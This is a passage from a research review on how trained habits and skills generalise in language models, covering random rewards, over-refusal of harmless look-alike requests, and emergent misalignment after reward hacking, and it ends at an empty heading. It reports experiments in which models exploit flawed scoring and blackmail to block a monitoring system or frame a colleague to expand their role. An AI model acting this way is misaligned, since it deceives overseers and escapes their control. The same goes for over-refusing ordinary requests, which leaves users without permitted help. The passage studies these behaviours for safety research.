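Researchers have not settled whether clipping or leaked questions explain the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything by itself, and report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They propose that strong models benefit because they produce few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by accident. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that it links to memorised answers. But it treats every question that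 changed from wrong to right as leaked, including any the model had learned to solve by reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

### One model at several stages of pretraining

A newer experiment suggests that leaked questions are unlikely to explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its development and gave each one reward training on artificially generated arithmetic problems. The model is 70 times the size of those in the controlled study, but the researchers did not choose its pretraining text.

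After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a point on average. After 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points, from 2.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3. The next copy came from just 5 billion tokens into mid-training, when the developers use a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text. Random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

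The effect of random rewards was uneven. Four of the eight runs from that copy reached between 59% and 77.5% and account for most of its average gain of 26.8 points. Across 12 copies from mid-training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. The response to correct rewards is better evidence that pretraining matters. Two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same correct rewards, so models with the same current score can differ greatly in what they are ready to learn.

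To remove any difference in the sampled answers, Mao and colleagues also trained two copies of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later copy had produced the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. When the earlier copy had produced them, the later copy gained 4.5 and the earlier copy 0.6.

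The averages exaggerate the difference, because the two copies started at different levels. With the later copy's answers, the odds of a correct solution became about 2.4 times as high in the later copy and 2.2 times as high in the earlier one. The best runs differ much more. With the earlier copy's answers, the later copy reached 80.0% in one run, while the earlier copy never exceeded 9.5%, which multiplied their odds by about 26 and 4. This suggests that further training had changed how the network responds to an update, as well as which answers it produces, but the evidence comes from the most extreme of 16 runs.

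Another test used training prompts that contained no real problems. Some consisted of an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the question. After training with random rewards on these prompts, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction alone was apparently enough to connect the nonsense prompts to real mathematics inside the network, as an explanation based on similarity would predict.

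The timing also depended on the task. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, training with correct rewards brought OLMo-2-7B to 97.5% on questions that required looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic. Pretraining can make a model ready for reward training on one kind of task before another, so a developer would have to test each kind separately.

Mid-training also helped in the controlled study. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reward training, the models scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than with reward training alone. Results on these problems were best when most of the computation went to reward training, while slightly easier problems benefited more from mid-training.

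Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models on chess and found that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was a good predictor of performance after a given amount of reward training. The speed at which reward rose also increased roughly in line with the number of pretraining tokens. A mathematics model with 1 billion parameters, ten times the size of those in the controlled study, showed the same pattern. This supports the view that pretraining largely decides how much a model gains from reward. But two models with the same loss could still differ in where a rewarded skill spreads, as the models that had read short and long school problems did.

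## When does a rewarded habit change a model's wider conduct?

Training changes a model's skills and also its habits, such as which requests it refuses, how it phrases its answers and whether it cheats. A habit can spread to inputs that look like the training inputs, as when a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones with similar wording. It can also spread to situations that are related in meaning but share almost no wording with the training inputs. For example, a model rewarded for cheating on programming tasks may become more willing to blackmail someone.

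### Refusals that reach harmless requests

A model trained to refuse violent requests may also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* analyses this over-refusal with the kernel. The study trains models only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so it shows how a trained habit spreads but does not test reward training.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As training continued, the models refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless requests that resembled them. By the end, the two larger models handled over 90% of harmful requests safely, but all three refused more than 20% of the harmless look-alikes. The smallest model's probability of refusing even ordinary requests reached about 10% during the early and middle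 parts of training.

To find out why, the researchers estimated the kernel among 25 harmful requests, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests. The kernel between harmful requests and look-alikes was large in magnitude from the start and stayed fairly stable throughout fine-tuning. They conclude that the models acquired this similarity in pretraining. The timing supports this conclusion, but they did not compare models with different pretraining, so the architecture may also contribute.

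They then tried to change the similarity by adding a short stage before the safety training. This stage pushed the representations of 500 harmful requests and 250 look-alikes apart in a middle layer, with the later layers frozen, and substantially reduced the kernel between the two groups. The safety training itself did not change. The table shows the results on OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 look-alikes that the added stage did not use, and the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely.

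| Model and training | Look-alikes answered (%) | Harmful requests handled safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, standard | 72 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, groups separated first | 83 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 34 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, groups separated first | 71 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 59 | 93 |
| Llama-3-8B, groups separated first | 85 | 91 |

Reducing the similarity also reduced the spread of refusals, which is good evidence for the middle claim, that a measurable similarity predicts transfer. The result also shows that 750 prompts can change a similarity that ordinary fine-tuning does not. But the added stage taught the models which requests were harmful, and that knowledge might have helped even without a change in the kernel. A comparison with a stage that separated two arbitrary groups of prompts would help rule out that explanation.

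It is harder to explain why the look-alikes had a larger kernel with ordinary requests than ordinary requests had with one another. One might therefore expect the 20,000 helpful answers in the training data to have at least partly protected the look-alikes from refusal. But the kernel's size doesn't include its sign, so it can't show whether they did.

### A figure of speech that spread

ChatGPT once offered a "Nerdy" personality, which used a prompt instructing the model to be playful and enthusiastic. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the training reward designed to encourage this personality also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, outputs with creature words tended to score higher than outputs for the same task without them.

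Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet mentions without the instruction rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

The habit could spread this fully and still appear mostly in Nerdy answers because the starting rates differed. Suppose the model uses a creature word in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of others, and training quadruples both rates. The rate rises by 3 percentage points in Nerdy answers and 0.03 in others, but the log probability rises by about 1.4 in both. The kernel formula predicts log probability, so the reward had almost equal influence with and without the instruction. This fits Tomihari's result that one component of the kernel favours a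 rewarded token in any context.

Rewards may not account for all of the spread in released models. OpenAI reused some model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning and found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The comparison made during training is therefore better evidence about the effect of rewards than the counts from released models.

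### From cheating to blackmail

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned on insecure code, began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Similar wording in the training data and the questions cannot easily explain this effect, which is called emergent misalignment. Their experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward training later that year. Their models had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

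In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used GRPO to reward the model for passing the tests on 103 programming problems. The tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would usually fail, but the scoring had flaws that let a model pass without solving the problem, and the training prompt hinted at them. By the end of training, which lasted 24 steps, the models that had learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time.

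The researchers measured wider conduct by averaging ten scores, with higher scores for worse conduct. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping with harmful plans. In the ninth test, the model could use blackmail to stop a system that would monitor it from being introduced. In the tenth, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role.

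The models' conduct became clearly worse at about the time they began to hack. It did not get worse in runs where the model never learned to hack, so reward training alone was not responsible.

Jose and Stastny then repeated the training, but told the models in the prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never hacked. The architecture, pretraining and programming problems were the same, so the added words must have changed how the rewarded behaviour generalised.

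### The same message in 56,000 documents

A developer may not control all of a model's later training, so it would be useful to give the model advance permission to reward hack. Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 artificial documents, or 200 million tokens, in which reward hacking helps developers find and repair flaws. They trained the model on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, then gave it the same reward training without the permission in the prompt.

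Judging by its answers, the model had accepted the message. It described reward hacking favourably, even in debates and under prompts designed to change its view. It also approved more of its own hacked solutions than the original model did.

The documents nevertheless did not reduce misalignment. After reward training, the four runs with documents had misalignment scores from 0.37 to 0.55, while the five hacking runs with neither documents nor permission scored from 0.25 to 0.36. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only one puts the four highest scores together, so the probability of this result by chance is 1/126 (p = 0.008). The runs with documents also had higher average scores on all ten measures.

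The documents alone had made the model worse on the blackmail test, so some of this difference existed before reward training. But the difference remained when the researchers excluded that test (p = 0.016). Models trained on the documents and then rewarded on a repaired version of the tasks also behaved better than those that had learned to hack. Reward hacking therefore added to the harm from the documents.

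The model with documents also learned to hack sooner, usually within 10 to 15 steps, so it might have received more training in hacking. Jose and Stastny think this is unlikely, because the updates nearly stop once every answer in a GRPO group earns the full reward, and because misalignment stayed flat after the hacking rate reached its maximum.

A second set, of 19,000 documents, worked as intended. It described reward hackers as people who favour consequentialist answers to moral questions, meaning answers that judge an action by its results. Neither the documents nor reward hacking alone made the model much more consequentialist, but the combination did. The documents had linked hacking to this moral outlook, and the later rewards for hacking strengthened both.

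### Existing associations and the training context

Jose and Stastny attribute the contrast to what the model had already learned. The original model had no strong link between hacking and consequentialism, so the documents could create one. But pretraining had presumably linked hacking with bad character, and a few hundred million tokens were not enough to undo what hundreds of billions or trillions had established. They suggest the documents may even have strengthened the link with bad character.

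This explanation fits the kernel account. If pretraining leads the network to use some of the same parameters for cheating on a test and for deceiving a person, the gradients for the two behaviours will overlap, and rewarding cheating will make deception more likely too. The model's stated opinion of hacking may depend on other parameters. That would explain how the documents could change what the model said without changing which other behaviours the reward affected. It would also make asking a model for its views a poor way to measure implicit similarity.

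The evidence for existing associations is still indirect. Jose and Stastny did not measure the strength of the existing association, and the two sets of documents differed in more than whether they opposed it. They also acknowledge that the first set created a new association between hacking and helpfulness, so the experiment does not clearly separate making associations from breaking them. More documents, documents about the exact flaws in the tasks, or training all the weights instead of small added matrices might have worked. They tested only one model and one set of tasks.

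An invented example shows how a permission in the prompt could work without changing the network's similarity. As in the earlier example, a model chooses between two actions, here an honest and a dishonest one, and its two weights start at zero. The first feature represents how far dishonesty would go against people's wishes, and the second whether the input is a programming task.

| Situation | Features | Probability of dishonesty after one reward, no permission | Probability after one reward, with permission |
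|---|---|---|---|
| Programming task | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Programming task with permission | (0, 1) | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Opportunity for blackmail | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Rewarding a model for dishonesty without permission also makes blackmail more likely. When the dishonesty is permitted, the probability of blackmail stays at 0.50, but cheating still spreads to programming tasks that lack the permission. Both cases have the same features and the same kernel between any two situations, and differ only in which situation the developer used for training.

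The success of inoculation prompts is therefore consistent with the strong claim that architecture and pretraining fix similarity before reward training, because a fixed similarity between whole contexts could produce both results. But architecture, pretraining and the rewarded behaviour are not enough to predict transfer, since a few words in the training prompt can change it. A developer would have to measure similarity using the exact training prompts.

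Permission might also work more simply, by making the model willing to hack from the outset, so that the reward has less to change. Raising the probability of hacking from 0.05 to 0.95 takes an increase of 5.9 in the logit, while going from 0.50 to 0.95 takes half as much. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the documents also made the model quicker to hack, yet its wider conduct became worse.

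### Reward training with weaker effects

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiments on four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Their results were less clear than Anthropic's. The models often learned to hack, but broad misalignment appeared in only some runs and tests.

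They also trained Olmo-7B six times, once with the original prompt and once with each of five additions to it, which ranged from forbidding hacking to requesting it. The model learned to hack in all six runs. The inoculation prompts had no clear benefit, and runs that used them had the highest rates of misalignment on the blackmail and framing tests.

This is only weak evidence against inoculation. Each prompt was tested in a single run, and misalignment was rare on most tests, so there was little for a prompt to prevent. Training also penalised the model for departing from its original output probabilities, and later results suggested that this penalty may reduce misalignment. When a reader pointed out the low rates and wide error bars, a member of the Golechha team agreed that these made it hard to draw conclusions. Jose and Stastny ran each condition several times and used a larger model,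 in which hacking had a clearer effect.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied programming tasks with flawed scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaws through reward training alone, without hints or documents about them.

Both models learned to hack frequently, and they also did so on some new kinds of task, including a chess game in which they could cheat. But they showed almost no increase in misalignment on personality questions, simulated conversations or the tests from Anthropic's study. When the researchers fine-tuned the same two models to imitate examples of insecure code, both became broadly misaligned. The models were therefore capable of emergent misalignment, and the form of training seems to have mattered.

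GPT-OSS-120b often wrote that it was going to cheat before it did so, but calling its conduct cheating was evidently not enough to make its other conduct worse. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the opposite of inoculation by adding a prompt that strongly condemned hacking. The model briefly hacked less, then went back to hacking, and its wider conduct hardly changed. But they added the prompt after the model had learned to hack, and the model never mentioned it in its reasoning, so the prompt may have had little influence on what the rewards reinforced.

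The table compares the three studies. All of them used reward training, although some runs also included training on documents beforehand.

| Study | How the models learned about the flaws | Wider misalignment | Effect of permission in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny | Hints in the prompt | Clear increase | Prevented the increase |
| Golechha and colleagues | Hints, documents or both | Inconsistent | No clear benefit |
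| Yudelson and Ivanov | Their own attempts | Almost none | Not tested |

Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about hacking may lead a model to treat many tricks as one trait, and perhaps to associate that trait with a malicious character. Without such documents, the model may learn the tricks separately. Hints in a prompt could have a similar effect, which would fit Jose and Stastny's results. But the studies also differed in their models, tasks and training settings, and Yudelson and Ivanov accept that longer or better-tuned training might have produced more misalignment. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with the hints and one without, until both hacked equally often.

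### What a misalignment score measures

Researchers who study emergent misalignment usually ask a model a small set of questions, have another model grade the answers, and count those that score below a threshold as misaligned. Two studies show that the resulting rate can be misleading. Both used supervised fine-tuning, but researchers use similar scoring after reward training.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first stage produced emergent misalignment. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove most of it, and the model stayed well behaved even when training on risky advice resumed. This suggested that a little safe training could restore good conduct and make it last.

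The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could again make the model misaligned. Part of the apparent change in values was therefore a response to the length of the training answers. The misalignment still occurred, so the experiment casts more doubt on claims about recovery than on the existence of the misalignment. The experiment covered one model and mainly one subject.

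An average score can also hide which behaviour changed. A model that is misaligned in 40% of cases on one test and never on seven others has an average of 5%. So does a model that is misaligned in 5% of cases on all eight tests, but only the second shows broad misalignment. In one of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a model framed its colleague in 65% of cases but was misaligned in no more than 5.5% of cases on each of the other three tests they list for it.

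Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned each of eight models once on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested them on 3,202 questions. Models with nearly the same rate of misalignment on the usual questions often differed widely in which behaviours had changed.

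A theory of similarity should predict where a habit spreads as well as how far, so the separate scores matter for testing it. If a theory predicted more deception and the model only became more abusive, the theory would be wrong, but a single misalignment rate could still appear to confirm it. This is less of a problem for Jose and Stastny's main comparison, because the runs with documents scored worse on all ten measures.

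Domingues and colleagues also dealt with several other sources of error:

- They left out questions from the training subject. A model trained on insecure code that then writes malware has not clearly gone beyond its training.
- They compared each model with its own state before fine-tuning, and tracked its general ability and coherence. A model that has become less capable may give bad advice by mistake.
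- For 12 of the 13 datasets, they trained another copy on the same prompts with harmless answers. These copies showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the prompts alone did not cause the effect.
- They used two judge models from different families, because earlier work had found that rates can change considerably with the judge and the threshold.

Misalignment was nearly absent in the copies with harmless answers, which is evidence that the effect is real, at least under supervised fine-tuning. Reward-training studies need a similar comparison, which Jose and Stastny made with their repaired tasks.

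### Does good conduct generalise as skills do?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether good conduct will carry over to new situations as readily as skills. Those who expect it to carry over less well often point out that skills improve results on almost any task. Even a badly designed task can teach a model to reason better, because reasoning helps it score higher on whatever is being rewarded. Good conduct increases the reward only if developers score it favourably, so if graders prefer flattery to honesty, training will strengthen flattery.

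They also argue that skills are easier for a model to correct. Suppose a model has learned from a quirk in its training data that logarithms usually begin with 2. When its calculations produce a program that doesn't work, it can look for the mistake. A model that has learned to make its users dependent on it gets no such signal, because its plans may still succeed. It might notice the tendency, but whether it tries to change depends on the values it already has.

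*Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) is more hopeful. It compares learning moral judgement with learning to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines can recognise one with four if it has learned well that tines and a handle make a fork. A six-tined fork is harder, and a wooden one with two tines seen from below is harder still. The essay describes it as very optimistic to expect moral judgement to generalise even as well as in the four-tine case. A model trained only on everyday requests may likewise handle similar requests well but fail when it has a chance to escape its developers' control.

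As a remedy, the essay proposes including such high-stakes decisions in training and varying the circumstances in which they arise. It suggests that good conduct can sometimes generalise further than skills, since people can apply their goals to a new situation as soon as they understand it. It also warns that the method could backfire. If most of a model's training rewards the pursuit of power, a model that reasons carefully about its goals may disregard the few examples in which it claims to be a helpful assistant.

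Experiments give this proposal mixed support. In CoinRun, training on a few levels with a misplaced coin made agents pursue the coin far more reliably. But results were less consistent when the over-refusal study added harmless look-alikes, with helpful answers, to the safety training. On OR-Bench, this raised the share of look-alikes that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 34% to 53%, left Llama-3-8B at 59%, and lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's share from 72% to 69%. Separating the representations first worked much better for all three models. A wider range of examples may therefore do little if the network still treats cases it should distinguish as alike.

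According to Jose and Stastny, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that training models on documents about good conduct improved their conduct in situations close to those in the documents. But the improvement often disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training in reasoning.

The kernel formula applies to conduct and skills in the same way, since both are patterns in a model's outputs. The argument that conduct generalises less well is mostly about what developers can check. A verifier can detect a wrong answer, but it may miss cheating that led to a right one. Skills don't always carry over either, as Hu and colleagues' comparison showed.

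Varied training could also help bad conduct spread. Suppose each task rewards both a general habit of looking for flaws in the scoring and a trick that works only on that task, and the two are equally easy to learn. As in the linear example with game levels, after training on nine tasks the general habit would supply 90% of the tendency to cheat, and it would carry over to a tenth task.

Yudelson and Ivanov used varied tasks partly to encourage such a general habit, but their models seem to have learned mostly specific tricks. On new tasks, the models often tried one trick and then stopped, even when a little exploration would have revealed an easy way to cheat. The researchers suggest that the tasks may still have been too similar, or that current models do not generalise well enough from them. A small penalty for long answers during training may also have discouraged exploration.

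## Can transfer be predicted before training?

If the middle claim is right, researchers should be able to forecast where a trained behaviour will spread by measuring similarity inside the model. If the strong claim is also right, they should be able to make that forecast from a measurement taken before training. Several groups have tested such forecasts, mostly for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation (DPO). The results depend heavily on what the researchers measured, and an attempt to forecast the effects of reward training in advance did badly.

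### One habit in 17 languages

The simplest case of transfer is a behaviour trained in English and tested in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train language models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless English texts, then gave them toxic prompts in 17 languages. For mGPT, the smallest model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the languages.

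Toxicity fell most in languages related to English, such as Spanish and German, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues could predict much of this difference from how well mGPT matched translations. They took 200 prompts available in all the languages and, for each non-English prompt, found the English prompt with the most similar representation. The more often the English prompt was the correct translation, the more toxicity fell in that language, with a correlation of 0.73.

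They also found a likely mechanism. Using only English text, they identified 36 neurons, out of mGPT's 196,608, that promote toxic words and become active before toxic continuations. Turning these neurons down, without any training, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO in English made the same neurons less active in every language. Toxic writing evidently uses some of the same parts of the network in all of these languages, as we would expect from the kernel account.

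But the four languages with the weakest transfer also had the least pretraining text. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) reports that the amount of pretraining text in each language best explains how much English training helped in that language. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may need a lot of text to learn how a language corresponds to English. Still, the amount of text alone might have predicted transfer equally well. To show that similarity improves the prediction, researchers would have to compare languages with equal amounts of text but different matching scores.

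### One value at a time

It is harder to predict how training one behaviour will affect others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding unnecessary padding, and helping people with legal but risky choices.

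Liu and colleagues trained copies of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. For DPO, they searched public preference data for pairs in which one answer clearly fitted the value better, and found at least 4,000 pairs for each of 49 of the values, using 4,000 per value. For SFT, they generated 5,000 example answers per value. The comparison covers 392 trained copies, one for each combination of value, model and training method.

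They tested each copy on scenarios in which two values call for different actions. There were 11,188 scenarios in total. In one, a gardener demands a definite yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost, so directness conflicts with caution. A judge model scored how well each response followed each value, and they averaged these scores over all the scenarios for a value to give that value a score between 0 and 1.

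The effect of training on one value v₁ on another value v₂ compares the score for v₂ before training, a, with the score afterwards, a′:

- If the score rises, the effect is (a′ − a)/(1 − a), the share of the possible improvement that training achieved.
- If it falls, the effect is (a′ − a)/a, so −1 means that the model no longer follows the value at all.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 as −0.5. For each model and training method, this gives a table of 49 trained values by 66 tested ones. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by DPO, the effect averaged 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 in absolute size on the others, so side effects were more than half as large as the intended effect.

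To predict these tables, Liu and colleagues computed a vector for each value. They had the untrained model write answers that supported the value and answers that opposed it, then subtracted the average activations for the opposing answers from those for the supporting ones. They used the cosine similarity between two values' vectors to predict transfer between them. Across all pairs of different values, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Comparing the values' written descriptions with a standard text-embedding model gave a correlation of only 0.05.

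The same text-embedding model predicted transfer much better when it compared example answers instead of descriptions, though still not as well as the activations did. The answers a value leads a model to write are evidently more informative than people's definitions of that value. This is a practical answer to Goodman's question about the respects in which things are similar, because it identifies which kind of similarity matters for transfer.

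The activation vectors also predicted how often models would return to their trained values after a violation, which the researchers had not used to choose the vectors. Liu and colleagues trained a model by DPO on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted an answer violating those values into the conversation and checked whether the model went back to following them. Models trained on sets with more similar vectors recovered more often, with a correlation of 0.43. For similarity of descriptions, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

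The scenarios limit what we can conclude about ordinary conduct. When two values conflict, a model can follow one more often only by following the other less often, so the test builds in some negative transfer. A model might become more direct when directness conflicts with caution, but remain just as cautious when the two don't conflict. All the training used DPO or SFT, so the result supports the middle claim for those methods but doesn't show whether it holds for reward training.

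### Stronger in one direction

The cosine similarity of two values is the same in either order, but transfer between them may not be. Suppose training on honesty raises caution by 0.3, while training on caution raises honesty by only 0.1. A symmetric measure predicts the same number for both effects, so at least one prediction must be wrong.

To estimate how much this matters, Liu and colleagues made each table symmetric (in this example, by putting 0.2 in both cells) and correlated it with the original. The overall correlation was 0.89, which they treat as the ceiling for any symmetric measure. The squared correlation is 79% at the ceiling and 20% for the activation vectors, so most of the variation that the vectors fail to predict is unrelated to direction. The ceiling is probably a little too high, because the symmetric table also contains the original's measurement errors, which are unpredictable.

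Transfer can be asymmetric, which is a more basic problem for any theory in which it depends only on distance. Among rewarded skills in language models, for example, chat training helped mathematics more than mathematics training helped chat. The kernel account can accommodate this even though the inner product of two gradients is symmetric, because the amount of transfer also depends on the lengths of the gradients and on how far training goes.

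For example, a model might have two trainable weights and receive two inputs, A with features (2, 0) and B with features (0.5, 0.87). Their inner product is 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.5, in either order.

| Training | Change in the weights | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A's logit by 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Raise B's logit by 2 | (1, 1.73) | 2 | 2 |

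Training on B transfers fully to A, but training on A gives B only a quarter of the gain. The cosine does not show this difference because it leaves out the lengths of the feature vectors. Latent policy gradients include these lengths, which is why they gave unequal transfer between a red cross and a red diamond.

Under the kernel account, one small step of basic reward training on either of two tasks should change the average reward on the other by about the same amount, because the mutual influence between two examples extends to the average rewards on whole tasks. Asymmetry can appear later if the model masters one task sooner or if the kernel changes.

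The algorithm can also make transfer asymmetric from the first step. GRPO usually takes the difference between each answer's reward and the group average, then divides it by the spread of rewards in the group. This gives relatively more weight to tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring transfer in both directions after a few steps of the basic algorithm and again at the end of training. Without such a test, any asymmetric result would be too easy to explain away afterwards.

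### Do different models agree?

Liu and colleagues also compared the models' similarity tables with one another and found an average rank correlation of 0.84. The Qwen and Olmo models come from different developers, yet they seem to group values in much the same way. This hints that the groupings come from pretraining text, since developers use much of the same web text. But all four models are transformers, so their similar architectures could also explain the agreement. Researchers could separate the two influences by training one architecture on different texts and different architectures on the same text.

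The tables of measured transfer agreed even more closely when the training method was the same, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. Correlations between DPO and SFT were only 0.58 to 0.69, even for copies of the same base model. The training method therefore had more influence than the choice among these models on where a value spread. The two methods also used different training texts, and DPO followed an extra round of SFT on neutral examples, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

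This complicates the strong claim because the same value spread differently in models with the same architecture and pretraining. A fixed kernel could still produce this result, since it compares particular training texts rather than the names of values. If so, measuring similarity on the actual training texts should improve the forecast. Liu and colleagues tried this for DPO, and the forecasts from activation vectors improved only slightly, possibly by chance. They suggest that their generated examples work about as well as the training texts because the contrast between supporting and opposing answers is clearer.

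The agreement between models also suggests that a developer who had already trained an older model on these values could use its table to predict transfer in a new one. The correlation would be about 0.9 if the training method and data were the same, which is twice the correlation for the activation vectors. The vectors would be most useful for values that nobody has yet trained a model on.

### Predicting which questions go wrong

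A developer may also want to know which questions a model will answer badly after training on harmful data. Even models with emergent misalignment answer some questions much worse than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied these differences in two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on narrow datasets such as insecure code and risky financial advice, then scored their answers to 320 questions about harm and 1,414 ordinary user questions.

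Before fine-tuning, the researchers recorded the model's activations for each question and measured how strongly they pointed along 150 random directions. They then fitted a regression to predict the question's alignment score after fine-tuning from these measurements. On held-out questions, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variance in that score. The pretrained model's own score on a question explained only about 9%, based on an average correlation of about 0.30 with the fine-tuned model's score.

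The regression uses activations from before training, but it also needs the fine-tuned model's scores on some of the questions. It can therefore predict that model's remaining scores, but not the result of a training run that has not started. It might also work without measuring similarity to the training data. If medical questions are easier to answer harmfully than grammar questions, the regression could learn this from the activations whatever the training data contained.

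Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues accept that the original model doesn't fully determine the outcome, since fine-tuning it on different harmful datasets produced noticeably different scores on the same questions.

Another of their analyses measures, before fine-tuning, how much of a test question's activation lies along the main directions of the training prompts' activations. Questions with more overlap tended to have activations that later shifted in the same direction as those of the training prompts. This result, which held for activations at the last token of the prompt, is what a similarity-based account predicts. But it only concerns changes in activations, and doesn't show whether those changes lead to harmful answers.

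### Forecasting which features will change

Forecasting which skills will suffer from training requires a different approach, because the training texts may have little in common with the tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, used a sparse autoencoder, the single-model counterpart of the sparse crosscoder with which Shi and colleagues listed features. Their forecast has two steps:

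1. They put two worked solutions from the training data into the prompt and record which 100 features change most. The assumption is that examples in a prompt affect a model in roughly the way that fine-tuning on such examples would.
2. For each field they want to predict, they put five worked solutions from that field into the prompt and measure how much the same 100 features change. A large change means that the field depends on features that training is likely to alter.

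The first step worked fairly well for SFT. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems, 57 of the 100 predicted features were among the 100 that changed most. The full forecast correlated above 0.7 with the changes in accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers 14 fields. This held for three models trained on mathematics, and for the Qwen model when trained on programming or on conversations about health.

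These correlations are probably too high, because the researchers tested only the fields with the largest and smallest changes in accuracy. Leaving out the middle raises a correlation. For example, a correlation of 0.5 across many normally distributed results rises to about 0.62 if only the highest and lowest quarters of the results are kept. The score also forecasts the size of a change but not its direction. This mattered little for mathematics training, which lowered accuracy in nearly every field, by 9.8 points in engineering but only 0.2 in law for the Qwen model. It would matter much more for reward training, which can raise accuracy in some fields and lower it in others.

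When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO, the forecast correlated only weakly with the changes in accuracy, and far fewer of the predicted features were among those that changed. They attribute this to reward training having no given solutions to imitate, which makes it hard to know which examples to put in the prompt. Their prompts contained reference solutions, while GRPO reinforces whatever successful solutions the model writes itself.

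A further test supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the predicted features with those that had actually changed during reward training, the correlation became strong. This test requires the trained model, so it is not a forecast, but it suggests that the second step works for reward training too and that the hard part is predicting which features the rewards will change. An obvious next experiment is to use the model's own correct solutions in the first step, since they are closer to what GRPO reinforces.

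### Measuring agreement during reward training

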